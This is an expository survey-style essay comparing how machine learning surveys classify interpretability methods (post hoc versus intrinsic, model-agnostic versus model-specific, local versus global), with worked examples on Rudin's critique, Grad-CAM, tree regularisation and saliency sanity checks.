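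The network also shows what is wrong with simulatability as a test of understanding. At one multiplication per second, using each of AlexNet's 62 million parameters just once would take a person almost two years, and they would end up with the network's answer but no reason for it. A network with a dozen weights would pass the test because it would take less than a minute, but its hidden values might still not correspond to anything people have a name for. Zhang and colleagues would presumably reject the small network and accept the enormous decision tree, while a test based on model size would accept the small network and reject the tree. A useful explanation generally needs both terms that mean something to people, as their definition requires, and few enough terms to follow, as simulatability requires.

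How complex an explanation can be depends on who needs it. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a decision at a patient's bedside leaves little time to study an explanation, whereas someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. Experts can also group details into larger units, and may prefer a bigger model that confirms what they know. An auditor might therefore be able to interpret a deep decision tree that is useless to a nurse. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) asks whether a linear model is interpretable and argues that researchers need to move past the word and choose specific definitions. Lipton similarly asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense. The surveys' yes-or-no definitions leave out differences between users, although Guidotti and colleagues list the user's time and expertise among the dimensions of interpretability. They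 found that few of the methods they reviewed considered expertise, and that none came with real experiments on how long people took to understand an explanation.

### How purpose determines scope

A survey's definition of interpretability rarely determines which papers it covers. Lipton considered mainly supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because he wanted to examine the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Guidotti and colleagues wanted to help researchers who need a certain kind of explanation for a certain kind of black box, which the survey defines as a model whose reasoning people can't understand. They therefore covered every kind of black box.

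Guidotti and colleagues sort methods partly by the type of black-box model each one can explain, and they discuss images and text as well as tables. Other authors sometimes describe this scope too narrowly. Schwalbe and Finzel, for example, list the survey as one of model-agnostic methods for tabular data.

Zhang and colleagues leave out theories of why networks do well on unseen data. This is consistent with their definition, since such theories concern neural networks as a class and don't explain a particular trained network in terms of its task. They also leave out generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool another, although their definition gives no reason to do so. They say only that generative models differ slightly from the networks they cover, and they acknowledge that many studies of GANs use similar ideas to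 interpret hidden neurons. Räuker and colleagues, by contrast, include work that applies network dissection to GANs.

Räuker and colleagues define interpretability broadly but survey only "inner" methods, which explain a network's internal structures and representations. They leave out black-box methods and input attribution, among others, but do not claim that these are less valuable. They chose inner methods because of the current interest in them, and because they suit editing a network by hand, reverse engineering what it has learned, and detecting knowledge that its outputs do not reveal.

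The same technique can be in or out of scope depending on how it is used. Gradient attribution is out of scope when it scores the pixels of an image, but in scope when it scores internal neurons. Shapley values are also in scope when they measure the importance of neurons. LIME is excluded because it doesn't use the network's internals.

Räuker and colleagues also include research that other surveys would be unlikely to class as interpretability. One example is continual learning, which trains networks to take on new tasks without forgetting old ones. Some of its techniques make weights or neurons specialise in particular tasks, so people can naturally describe them by those tasks, although the researchers who developed these techniques did not emphasise interpretation. Another example is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs designed to fool it. Räuker and colleagues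 include it because it can make a network's internal features easier to interpret, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat robustness as a separate subject.

These choices explain why two surveys of neural network interpretability can have few papers in common. Only one of the four types of explanation in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, hidden semantics, falls fully within Räuker and colleagues' scope. Räuker and colleagues leave out scores for input features, training examples that influenced a prediction, and rules inferred from outputs alone. Both surveys cover some methods that change the network, such as prototype networks and training a network to behave like a decision tree. Zhang and colleagues have no category for comparing the representations of two networks or for dividing a network into modules.

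The overlap is also smaller because the surveys were written at different times. Räuker and colleagues review more than 300 works, including some from 2022, while a journal accepted Zhang and colleagues' survey in July 2021. Räuker and colleagues also list 18 earlier surveys and critiques that overlap with their own and explain how each differs. Some are position papers, some cover only language models or only single neurons, and others, including Adadi and Berrada's, mostly cover methods outside the scope of Räuker and colleagues' survey.

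## Post hoc or intrinsic

A post hoc method explains a model that someone has already trained. An intrinsic method makes the model interpretable through its design or training. LIME is clearly post hoc, because it can explain a classifier years after the developers finished it. A short decision tree trained directly on the data is clearly intrinsic. Many other methods are harder to place, because the distinction combines three questions:

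- Does the method start before the model has finished training, or only afterwards?
- Does it change the network?
- Can people understand the model without a further tool?

LIME is post hoc and the decision tree is intrinsic by every criterion. LIME is applied after training, doesn't change the model, and is an additional tool the user needs to understand it. The tree's designer chose an understandable form before training, so the user needs only the tree.

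Semantic bottleneck networks have features of both post hoc and intrinsic methods. Researchers insert a layer into a trained image network, with each dimension of the layer standing for a named concept, and then train the connections into that layer and the part of the network that follows it. The method starts after the original training, but it changes the network, and people can read the inserted layer. Schwalbe and Finzel call this approach post hoc, but they list it under self-explaining models and define post hoc methods as ones that leave the trained model unchanged.

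### What the rival names refer to

"Ante hoc" is the opposite of "post hoc" and suggests a difference in timing. Räuker and colleagues classify methods by timing, but they use the word "intrinsic" instead of "ante hoc". They call a method intrinsic if researchers use it during training and post hoc if they use it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call a method "active" if it changes the network's architecture or training and "passive" if it doesn't. The two criteria usually classify methods the same way, but a method that fine-tunes a trained network comes after training and still changes the network.

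Other terms describe whether people can understand the model itself. Lipton calls understandable models transparent, as do Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and Murdoch and colleagues use the term "model-based interpretability". Schwalbe and Finzel use "intrinsic" in this sense, with "ante hoc" as a synonym, and their examples include rules, decision trees and linear models.

"Intrinsic" therefore has two meanings. Räuker and colleagues class adversarial training as intrinsic because it happens during training. The resulting network may still have millions of weights that nobody can follow, so it wouldn't be intrinsically interpretable in Schwalbe and Finzel's sense.

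"Self-explaining" usually describes a model that supplies an explanation along with its answer. *INTERACTION* (2022) classifies its method as self-explaining because people can directly interpret the explanations it generates. These are written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "in-built" for interpretations closely integrated into the model.

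### Self-explaining models and other intermediate classes

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, cross this distinction with the one between local and global explanations. An approach is self-explaining if it produces the explanation at the same time as the prediction, from information that the model generates while making it. It is post hoc if it needs an additional operation after the prediction. They sorted 50 papers from seven years of the main language-processing conferences, and at least two reviewers classified each one:

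| | Self-explaining | Post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 papers | 11 papers |
| Global | 1 paper | 3 papers |

"Post hoc" here means after the prediction, not after training. So if a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable computes attention weights on the way to its answer, those weights count as a self-explanation, even when a researcher first looks at them long after training. Of the 35 papers on local self-explaining approaches, 22 explain a prediction by scoring features, often with attention. The high count therefore doesn't show that most researchers were building models that people could understand as a whole.

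Gradient saliency doesn't fit the definition well. It requires a separate backward pass after the network produces its output, which should make it post hoc, but Danilevsky and colleagues list it as an operation in both local categories. They are less troubled by the small number of global papers, because they looked for work that justifies predictions and left out work that explains a model's general behaviour.

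Schwalbe and Finzel place two classes of models between intrinsic and post hoc. Blended models, sometimes called interpretable by design, combine an understandable part with an opaque one. In a logic tensor network, for example, people can read the logical rules that constrain the outputs, but a neural network determines whether each condition in a rule holds. Self-explaining models produce an additional output, such as an attention map or a sentence, that explains a single prediction.

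The two surveys therefore classify decision trees differently. Danilevsky and colleagues give decision trees as an example of a global self-explaining model, because the tree that makes the predictions also explains them. Schwalbe and Finzel consider a tree intrinsically interpretable and say it needs no additional output.

### Hard cases

The three questions make it easier to see why surveys have trouble with certain methods.

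| Method | When does it start? | Does it change the network? | What does the user read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree regularisation | During training | Yes | A separate tree that imitates the network |
| Prototype layer | Before training | Yes | The prototypes, but not how the network computes similarity |
| Attention weights | Before training, if a designer adds attention; otherwise whenever someone reads them | Only if a designer adds attention | Scores that the network computes anyway |
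| Sparse autoencoder on a frozen network | After training | No | Dictionary entries that someone still has to interpret |
| Explanation prompted after the answer | After training | No | Ordinary text |
| Chain of thought | During training or at the prompt | Only if developers train the model to write it | Ordinary text |

**Tree regularisation** rewards a network during training for behaving like a small decision tree. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, contrast it with techniques for understanding already trained models, and both Zhang and colleagues and Räuker and colleagues classify it as active or intrinsic. But to understand the trained network, the user still reads a tree fitted to the network's predictions, as in ordinary rule extraction.

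The training makes this imitation easier but not exact. Across 12 prediction tasks on synthetic, medical and speech data, the tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of test examples. In the synthetic task, Wu and colleagues had written the rule that generated the labels, and even the simplest tree was consistent with it. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) describes a version for cases where one small tree imitates the whole network poorly. This version encourages the network to resemble a small tree within each of several predefined contexts, so the user still reads trees rather than the network.

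A prototype layer can more reasonably be called intrinsic, because the network uses the prototypes to reach its answer. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, compares patches of a photograph with patches it has learned from the training images. It can support the answer "sparrow" by showing that the beak resembles the beaks of other sparrows, without using a second model. However, the user can't see why the network rates two beaks as similar, because the layers that compute the similarity are still opaque. Schwalbe and Finzel class ProtoPNet as self-explaining, but it would also fit their description of a blended model. Räuker and colleagues class prototype networks as self-explaining and intrinsic, but warn that explanations from self-explaining models can be unfaithful and can be manipulated by adversarial inputs.

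Whether **attention weights** count as an intrinsic or post hoc method depends on why the network has attention. Adding an attention layer partly to show which words matter is intrinsic. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention anyway, so studying it in a finished transformer requires no change to the network and is post hoc. Räuker and colleagues therefore label the study of attention as both. Under either label, researchers dispute whether the weights explain the output, since the network uses them but also transforms the information they select in many other ways.

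A sparse autoencoder trained on a frozen network is a post hoc method, because only the autoencoder learns and the language model's weights stay the same. Räuker and colleagues likewise class probing as post hoc, although researchers have to train the probe. The autoencoder's dictionary also needs further interpretation. The classification changes if engineers insert the autoencoder into the model and replace the original activations with its imperfect reconstructions, because this alters the network and may change its predictions.

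Researchers can pursue the same aim during training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys language models that are interpretable by design and lists "latent sparsity induction", or encouraging sparse internal representations, as one of five design principles. A sparsity method is therefore intrinsic if the language model itself learns sparse representations, and post hoc if a second network extracts them later.

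### When a language model explains itself

People can read a language model's written explanations without any further tool. Räuker and colleagues class such explanations as self-explaining and therefore intrinsic, even when a user gets them simply by prompting a large language model. They compare this to asking a person for their reasons instead of studying their brain. Including prompted explanations conflicts with their own criterion, because the user writes the prompt after training and changes nothing in the network. Räuker and colleagues also say it is very unclear how accurately these explanations describe the model's decision making.

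*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses a different distinction for methods that produce written explanations. It calls them intrinsic if they make a model reason about its behaviour to predict better, and post hoc if they explain a prediction the model has already made. The survey covers only the post hoc kind, known as rationalisation.

The division is useful for considering a chain of thought, the steps a language model writes before its answer. Each piece of text the model writes can depend on everything before it, so these steps can influence the answer. An explanation the user requests after the answer cannot, which makes the chain of thought a better candidate for an intrinsic explanation.

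But steps written before an answer don't necessarily affect it. Suppose a model writes five steps before choosing B on a multiple-choice problem. If a researcher replaces the third step with a contradictory one and the model still chooses B, the answer may not have depended on that step. The model might have selected B from the question alone and written steps to fit, in which case the steps would be a rationalisation even though they preceded the answer. A single edit is weak evidence because the model may have corrected the error, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with many edits and problems.

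Developers now train models to write chains of thought, mainly to get better answers, and this complicates the classification further. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an active method changes the network or its training for the sake of interpretability, so training for better answers wouldn't qualify. Räuker and colleagues have no such requirement, and they include some training methods whose inventors had other aims. A model trained to reason in writing could therefore count as intrinsic under Räuker and colleagues' scheme but not as active under Zhang and colleagues' scheme.

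The 2026 survey of intrinsic interpretability points to a stricter standard. Besides sparsity, its principles are functional transparency, concept alignment, explicit modularisation and representational decomposability. These seem to concern how a model is built and how it represents information, so a model apparently doesn't satisfy any of them merely by writing out its reasoning. The stricter standard is sensible, because if writing out reasoning were enough, any fluent model would count as intrinsically interpretable, even one whose explanations were all false.

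### Rudin's case against post hoc explanation

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her two main premises are that post hoc explanations are unreliable and that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy.

She first argues that no explanation of a black box can have perfect fidelity. If it matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't trust the explanation or the model.

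This argument works well against surrogate models, which are what Rudin means by explanations, but less well against methods used to make narrower claims. She gives the example of a counterfactual explanation that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by running the model again. The explanation is incomplete but not necessarily false.

Her objection to incomplete explanations is therefore more important. In one of her examples, two saliency maps of the same photograph look almost identical, though one shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. Both may accurately show which part of the image the network uses, but neither shows how the network uses it. She also doubts that counterfactuals are enough, partly because the smallest useful change can differ from person to person.

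Someone who has both the surrogate and the black box can also partly address the 90% problem by comparing their outputs on the case at hand and discarding the explanation if they differ. This doesn't help when the two produce the same output for different reasons. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate that uses race can approximate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

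The COMPAS case is at least as much about secrecy as about post hoc methods. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. An auditor with full access could check whether race was an input. A bank that explains its own neural network has that access, but it still has to work out what the network does with its inputs, which is harder.

An unreliable explanation can also be good enough for some purposes. Wu and colleagues showed a clinician a decision tree trained to imitate a network that predicted deaths among hospital patients with sepsis. The tree predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for other young patients with organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. In a test with a smaller network, the tree and network agreed only 81% on this outcome,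 the lowest of the 12 tasks, so the pattern might have come from the tree rather than the network. That risk is acceptable when someone will check the hypothesis against the data, but not when the explanation is used to change a patient's treatment.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The premise about accuracy matters more in practice, because an imperfect explanation may be worth accepting if the black box is much more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She says that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests.

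One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. The best predictors they found were simple models with a few meaningful features.

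Her other main example is a set of three rules for the task that COMPAS performs. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, their rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having so many factors may make COMPAS less accurate in practice, because people can enter them wrongly. If people have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 factors wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

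An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

training error + λ × number of rules,

where training error is the share of training examples that the rules get wrong. With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The formula thus allows some loss of accuracy in exchange for a shorter list. Rudin's claim is that the loss is often negligible, and here the evidence is narrower than her conclusion. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, so matching it says little about how well a neural network would do. She also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, which is better evidence, but only for data of this kind.

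Wu and colleagues report a less favourable result. Decision trees trained on their own were noticeably less accurate than the tree-regularised networks, even on the sepsis data, which consist of meaningful features such as vital signs and laboratory results. Rudin would probably question the comparison, because the trees came from standard software that doesn't search for the best possible tree. She says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. A better tree-learning algorithm might close the gap, but her argument doesn't show that it would on these data.

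The same experiments show that accuracy also depends on how simple the explanation has to be. When predicting which patients would need mechanical ventilation, a tree-regularised network reached an AUC of 0.88 only when the tree that imitated it had an average path of 60 questions. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs ventilation above a random patient who doesn't. A better design, a hybrid of a network and a simpler statistical model, reached the same AUC with 28 questions, but that is still a lot for a doctor to follow.

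For images, Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought large gains in performance, and claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Results depend on how much of the network designers try to make understandable. Räuker and colleagues report that capsule networks, in which groups of neurons stand for particular features, did very well on handwritten digits but had not been competitive on harder image collections. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) describes self-explaining networks, some with prototype layers, that maintain or improve performance by preserving most of the original black box, which people still can't interpret.

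Interpretable models can also take more work to build. Rudin acknowledges that they may require difficult optimisation and subject experts, but she thinks this effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do. They don't always need much more computing time. CORELS found its best list for the Florida data in under a minute, and tree regularisation added about 4% to training time in one speech experiment when Wu and colleagues updated the estimate of the tree's size only every 25 passes through the data.

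Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. People could support the weaker rule without accepting her view of the trade-off, and it would produce the comparisons needed to test that view.

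## Model-agnostic or model-specific

A model-agnostic method works on any kind of model because it uses only inputs and outputs. A model-specific method also uses parts of the model's internals, such as weights or gradients, so it works only on models that have those parts. Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, define the two classes by what the explainer receives. Suppose a model takes an input from a set X and parameters from a set P, and returns an output in a set Y. A model-agnostic explainer receives outputs paired with inputs (elements of Y × X), while a model-specific explainer also receives the parameters (elements of Y × X × P).

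Dividing methods into model-agnostic and model-specific is too coarse for neural networks. Integrated Gradients works on any differentiable model, including a logistic regression, while Grad-CAM was designed for networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers medical decision support, nevertheless lists both as architecture-specific saliency maps.

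### A ladder of access

It is more informative to ask how much access each method needs:

| What the user needs | Which models have it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of the user's choice | All | LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Gradients of the output with respect to the input | Differentiable models | Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Activations in hidden layers, often with gradients | Neural networks | TCAV, Deep SHAP |
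| A particular type of layer | Some neural networks | Grad-CAM, CAM |
| The ability to retrain | Any model, if the user has the training data | Leave one feature out |

Even LIME has to run the model on new variants of an input, so a journalist with only a log of a bank's past inputs and decisions couldn't use it.

SHAP appears twice because Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic and Deep SHAP is not, although surveys usually label SHAP as a whole model-agnostic. For linear models, *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the third edition of Molnar's book, describes a simpler calculation that multiplies a feature's value by its weight and subtracts the average of that product over the data. If the weight is 2, the value is 5 and the average value is 3, the score is 10 − 6 = 4. This calculation is model-specific because it uses the model's weights, but Kernel SHAP could estimate the same score from the model's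 outputs alone.

Access to gradients mainly saves time. Someone who can see only precise output scores can estimate a gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and measuring the effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this takes about 150,000 runs of the network instead of one backward pass. Anyone with enough time could therefore work out gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients from those scores alone.

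Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different hidden activations. LIME gives both networks the same explanations, apart from chance differences in its random samples. TCAV uses a layer's activations to test for a concept, so it might show that stripes matter in a layer of one network but not in the corresponding layer of the other.

Grad-CAM also needs a suitable layer. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, each a small grid of activations showing where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in a feature map and averages these gradients to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. CAM, an older method, takes its weights from the network's last layer. This works only if the network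 averages each feature map and passes the averages straight to a linear layer. For other networks, the user has to replace the final layers and retrain.

The ability to retrain a model doesn't fit neatly at the top of a ranking of access levels, because a method can require retraining without using the model's internals. "Leave one feature out," for example, retrains the model without a certain feature and measures how much the error grows. Molnar lists it as model-agnostic, but a customer who can only submit inputs can't use it, though they could use LIME.

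*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) also uses more than two classes, but it sorts methods by the models they work on rather than the access they need. Its classes are methods for any model, for a family of models (such as linear ones), and for one particular kind (such as decision trees). Integrated Gradients is hard to place here too, since it works on linear models and neural networks but not on ordinary decision trees. This scale helps a user check whether a method suits a random forest, while the access ladder is more useful to someone who already has a neural network and wants to know what access to request from its owner.

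### The distinction in rule extraction

Researchers drew a similar distinction in the 1990s, when they were trying to extract if-then rules from small neural networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, divided the methods into three classes. Decompositional methods derive rules from the weights, neuron by neuron, pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's outputs, and eclectic methods combine the two.

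Zhang and colleagues describe a decompositional method called the KT algorithm. Suppose a network with a single neuron approves a loan when the neuron's total is above zero. A steady job adds 4, savings add 3, a past default subtracts 3, a newly opened account subtracts 1, and the neuron always subtracts 5. The algorithm first looks for favourable inputs that are enough for approval by themselves, and finds that a job and savings give 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. It then checks which unfavourable inputs have to be absent. A default would reduce the total to −1, but a new account would reduce it only to 1. The rule is therefore "if the applicant has a job and savings and no past default, approve".

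Using the signs of the weights reduces the search from 3ⁿ combinations of n inputs to 2ⁿ, because a rule can only require or ignore each favourable input and forbid or ignore each unfavourable one. A pedagogical method would test the network on all 16 possible applications, find that it approves two of them, and derive the same rule without using the weights.

Some decompositional methods also change the network. Zhang and colleagues describe one that groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, removes the unimportant groups and retrains the network. This requires far more access than only reading the weights. At the other extreme, the pedagogical method TREPAN, introduced in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. This procedure doesn't require the model to be a neural network,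 so TREPAN is model-agnostic in today's terms.

However, the old classes don't always match the access a method needs. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, checks possible rules by working out which ranges of activation throughout the network are consistent with them. This requires the weights, but researchers usually class the method as pedagogical because its rules relate inputs to outputs without including hidden neurons. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) added a fourth class to the scheme, "compositional", mainly for recurrent networks, which process sequences. Compositional methods use the network's internal states but don't build their rules neuron by neuron.

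### Whether intrinsic methods count

Surveys differ on whether the distinction applies to intrinsic methods. An older version of Molnar's taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, says that interpreting an intrinsically interpretable model is always model-specific because, for example, regression weights exist only in a regression. Barbiero and colleagues cite Molnar for this rule, and the 2025 medical survey repeats it. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) implies it by including linear model weights and decision tree cut-offs among the things model-specific tools use.

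*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) applies the model-agnostic/model-specific distinction only to post hoc methods. The third edition of Molnar's book does the same, so papers that cite him for applying it more broadly rely on a scheme he has since changed.

The narrower use of "model-specific" is better. The broader rule counts every intrinsic method as model-specific, so the label adds no information about those methods. The rule also groups linear regression, which needs no separate explainer, with Grad-CAM, which is one. Barbiero and colleagues' formal definitions support the narrower use too. Their model-specific explainer receives the inputs, outputs and parameters of another model, but their intrinsic explainer has no other model to explain. The rule that intrinsic explainers are model-specific comes from Molnar and doesn't follow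 from these definitions.

The broader rule also hides differences between intrinsic methods. Tree regularisation, which trains a network to behave like a small decision tree, needs gradients and control over training but no particular kind of layer, whereas a prototype network such as ProtoPNet needs a specially designed layer. An engineer who wants to keep an existing architecture could use tree regularisation but not ProtoPNet, and calling both model-specific wouldn't help with that choice.

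Model-agnostic methods can also be used on interpretable models. For example, one can shuffle a feature's values across the dataset and measure how much a decision tree's error increases, just as one can with a neural network. The labels "model-agnostic" and "intrinsically interpretable" don't conflict here, because the first describes the explanation method and the second describes the model.

### Why surveys of neural networks drop the distinction

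Saying that a method needs gradients rules out ordinary decision trees and random forests but almost no neural networks, so it is more useful in a survey that covers every kind of model. Zhang and colleagues, who survey neural networks, don't use the model-agnostic or model-specific distinction as one of their three dimensions. Their overview table puts LIME in the same cell as gradient saliency and a version of Grad-CAM because all three are passive methods that give scores for one input. They make the distinction only when discussing rule extraction, where they separate decompositional from pedagogical methods.

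The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods is even less useful in the survey by Räuker and colleagues, which leaves out black-box methods. Every method it covers needs something inside the network, so the distinction helps define the survey's scope but can't classify the methods in it.

Both decisions make sense for researchers who study their own networks. But other users may not be able to get a model's gradients. A hospital that rents a diagnostic network, for example, may only be able to upload scans and receive scores. It could then use LIME but not gradient saliency, a difference that Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't show. Even researchers with full access have to change some image networks before they can use CAM on them.

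### A survey with two meanings of the term

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes passive methods as "model-agnostic and easy to deploy". Its examples include CAM, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the output score, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it. All four methods need gradients or internal values, so none is model-agnostic in the usual sense.

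The rest of the survey suggests that Wan and colleagues use the term loosely here rather than misunderstand the methods. They later explain that CAM uses activation maps, that Grad-CAM adds gradients, and that LRP goes through the network layer by layer. When they compare passive and active methods, they say that passive ones apply to any trained model without modification, which is probably what they mean by "model-agnostic" in the earlier paragraph. They use the term in its standard sense when they discuss methods that alter the input and watch the output, and they point out that such methods suit black boxes.

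The looser meaning doesn't fit all the examples either, since CAM requires changes to networks that lack the right final layers. A reader who took the paragraph literally might choose Grad-CAM for a network they can use only through a company's website, then discover that Grad-CAM requires the network's activations and gradients.

### Access and fidelity

A method may not need access to a model's internals to describe it faithfully. Molnar says that counterfactual explanations, which can be as model-agnostic as LIME, faithfully reflect the model's predictions. More access still seems likely to help, since LIME estimates how a network behaves from a sample of its outputs, whereas LRP follows the calculation itself. Molnar gives some support to this when he warns that LIME and SHAP are themselves a kind of model on top of the original one, and so may be unsuitable for justifying high-stakes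 decisions.

More access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Räuker and colleagues note that a gradient-based explanation is only as good as the linear approximation behind it, which is why gradient saliency can give a score of zero to the only input that matters.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains learned behaviour should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Guided backpropagation is a form of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It needs more access than plain gradients because it modifies the backward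 pass at each layer, yet it did worse on this test.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found the same weakness in more methods in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). They tested several methods that alter the backward pass, including versions of LRP, and all except DeepLIFT largely ignored the weights of later layers. An LRP map can therefore show little about how the network chose one class over another, even though it comes from a detailed trace through the network.

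Later work also found problems with the test itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that maps with no useful information could score well on it, and that a good map needn't change completely. When only the upper layers are random, the layers below still produce the same activations, and the strongest of these are still likely to have a large effect on the output. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a method, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

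Wan and colleagues' claims about fidelity are harder to assess because they are mostly qualitative and partly conflict. They say that passive methods have limited fidelity and active methods have superior fidelity. But they also say that heatmaps have high fidelity because they directly reflect signals inside the model, and most of the heatmaps they discuss come from passive methods.

Their own measurements show large differences among active methods. They tested six concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use them to choose a class. If those concepts determine the answer, removing the most influential ones should make the model less confident. The fidelity score based on this drop in confidence was 0.84 for the best model, but only 0.02 for the original concept bottleneck design and zero for another. Building concepts into a network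 therefore isn't enough to show that the explanation is faithful, although a low score doesn't prove that the concepts are irrelevant, since a model may spread its evidence over many of them.

Wan and colleagues also compared 12 methods related to CAM on photographs of birds. They removed the pixels that each heatmap ranked as most important and measured how far the network's confidence fell, with a larger fall counting as higher fidelity. Three of the results help to separate the effects of different kinds of access:

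| Method | What it uses besides activations | Fall in confidence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Gradients | 0.177 | 108 ms |
| AblationCAM | Outputs after switching off feature maps | 0.175 | 3,844 ms |
| EigenCAM | Nothing | 0.088 | 887 ms |

AblationCAM did almost as well as Grad-CAM without using gradients, but took about 36 times as long. EigenCAM, which uses the dominant pattern in the activations without measuring its effect on the output, did half as well. In this test, then, fidelity depended on measuring the activations' effect on the output, and gradients were a fast way to do that. All 12 methods need a layer's activations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model-agnostic method such as LIME would have done worse.

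## Local or global

A local explanation describes how a model behaves on one input, and a global explanation describes how it behaves over all inputs. Speith reviewed eleven papers that contain taxonomies and found only three distinctions that they broadly share: local or global, post hoc or intrinsic, and model-agnostic or model-specific.

Zhang and colleagues define the distinction by the input space, the set of all inputs a network could receive. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs a local explanation. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank's model penalises older people needs a global one, because a single refusal can't reveal a pattern. Developers may need either. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of language processing, suggests local explanations for debugging unusual cases and global ones for improving a component of the model.

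A very small network is enough to show where the distinction becomes difficult. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁),

where relu keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. One neuron is active when x₁ is larger and the other when x₂ is larger, so the output is always the gap between the two inputs. Suppose that each input ranges from 0 to 4, so that the possible inputs fill a square. At (3, 1) the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, −1), because raising x₁ widens the gap and raising x₂ narrows it. At (1, 3) the output is also 2, but the gradient is (−1, 1). Each gradient is a correct local explanation, and "the output is the gap between the inputs" is a correct global one.

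The gradient at (3, 1) is the same wherever x₁ is larger, which is half the square, but someone who has calculated it only at (3, 1) can't know that. It therefore matters whether "local" refers to the inputs an explanation is meant to cover or to the inputs for which it holds. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the first standard, defining "local" and "global" by what an explanation aims to explain. Schwalbe and Finzel use the second. They call an explanation global if it is valid for all inputs, and they consider a surrogate model valid where one can expect it to match the original closely. A surrogate fitted to the whole square but wrong almost everywhere is global only by the first standard.

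### Between local and global

Zhang and colleagues call an explanation semi-local if it covers, for example, a group of similar inputs. One of their examples is Anchors, a method that starts from one input and looks for an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy its conditions, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same prediction as the starting input. Anchors looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough.

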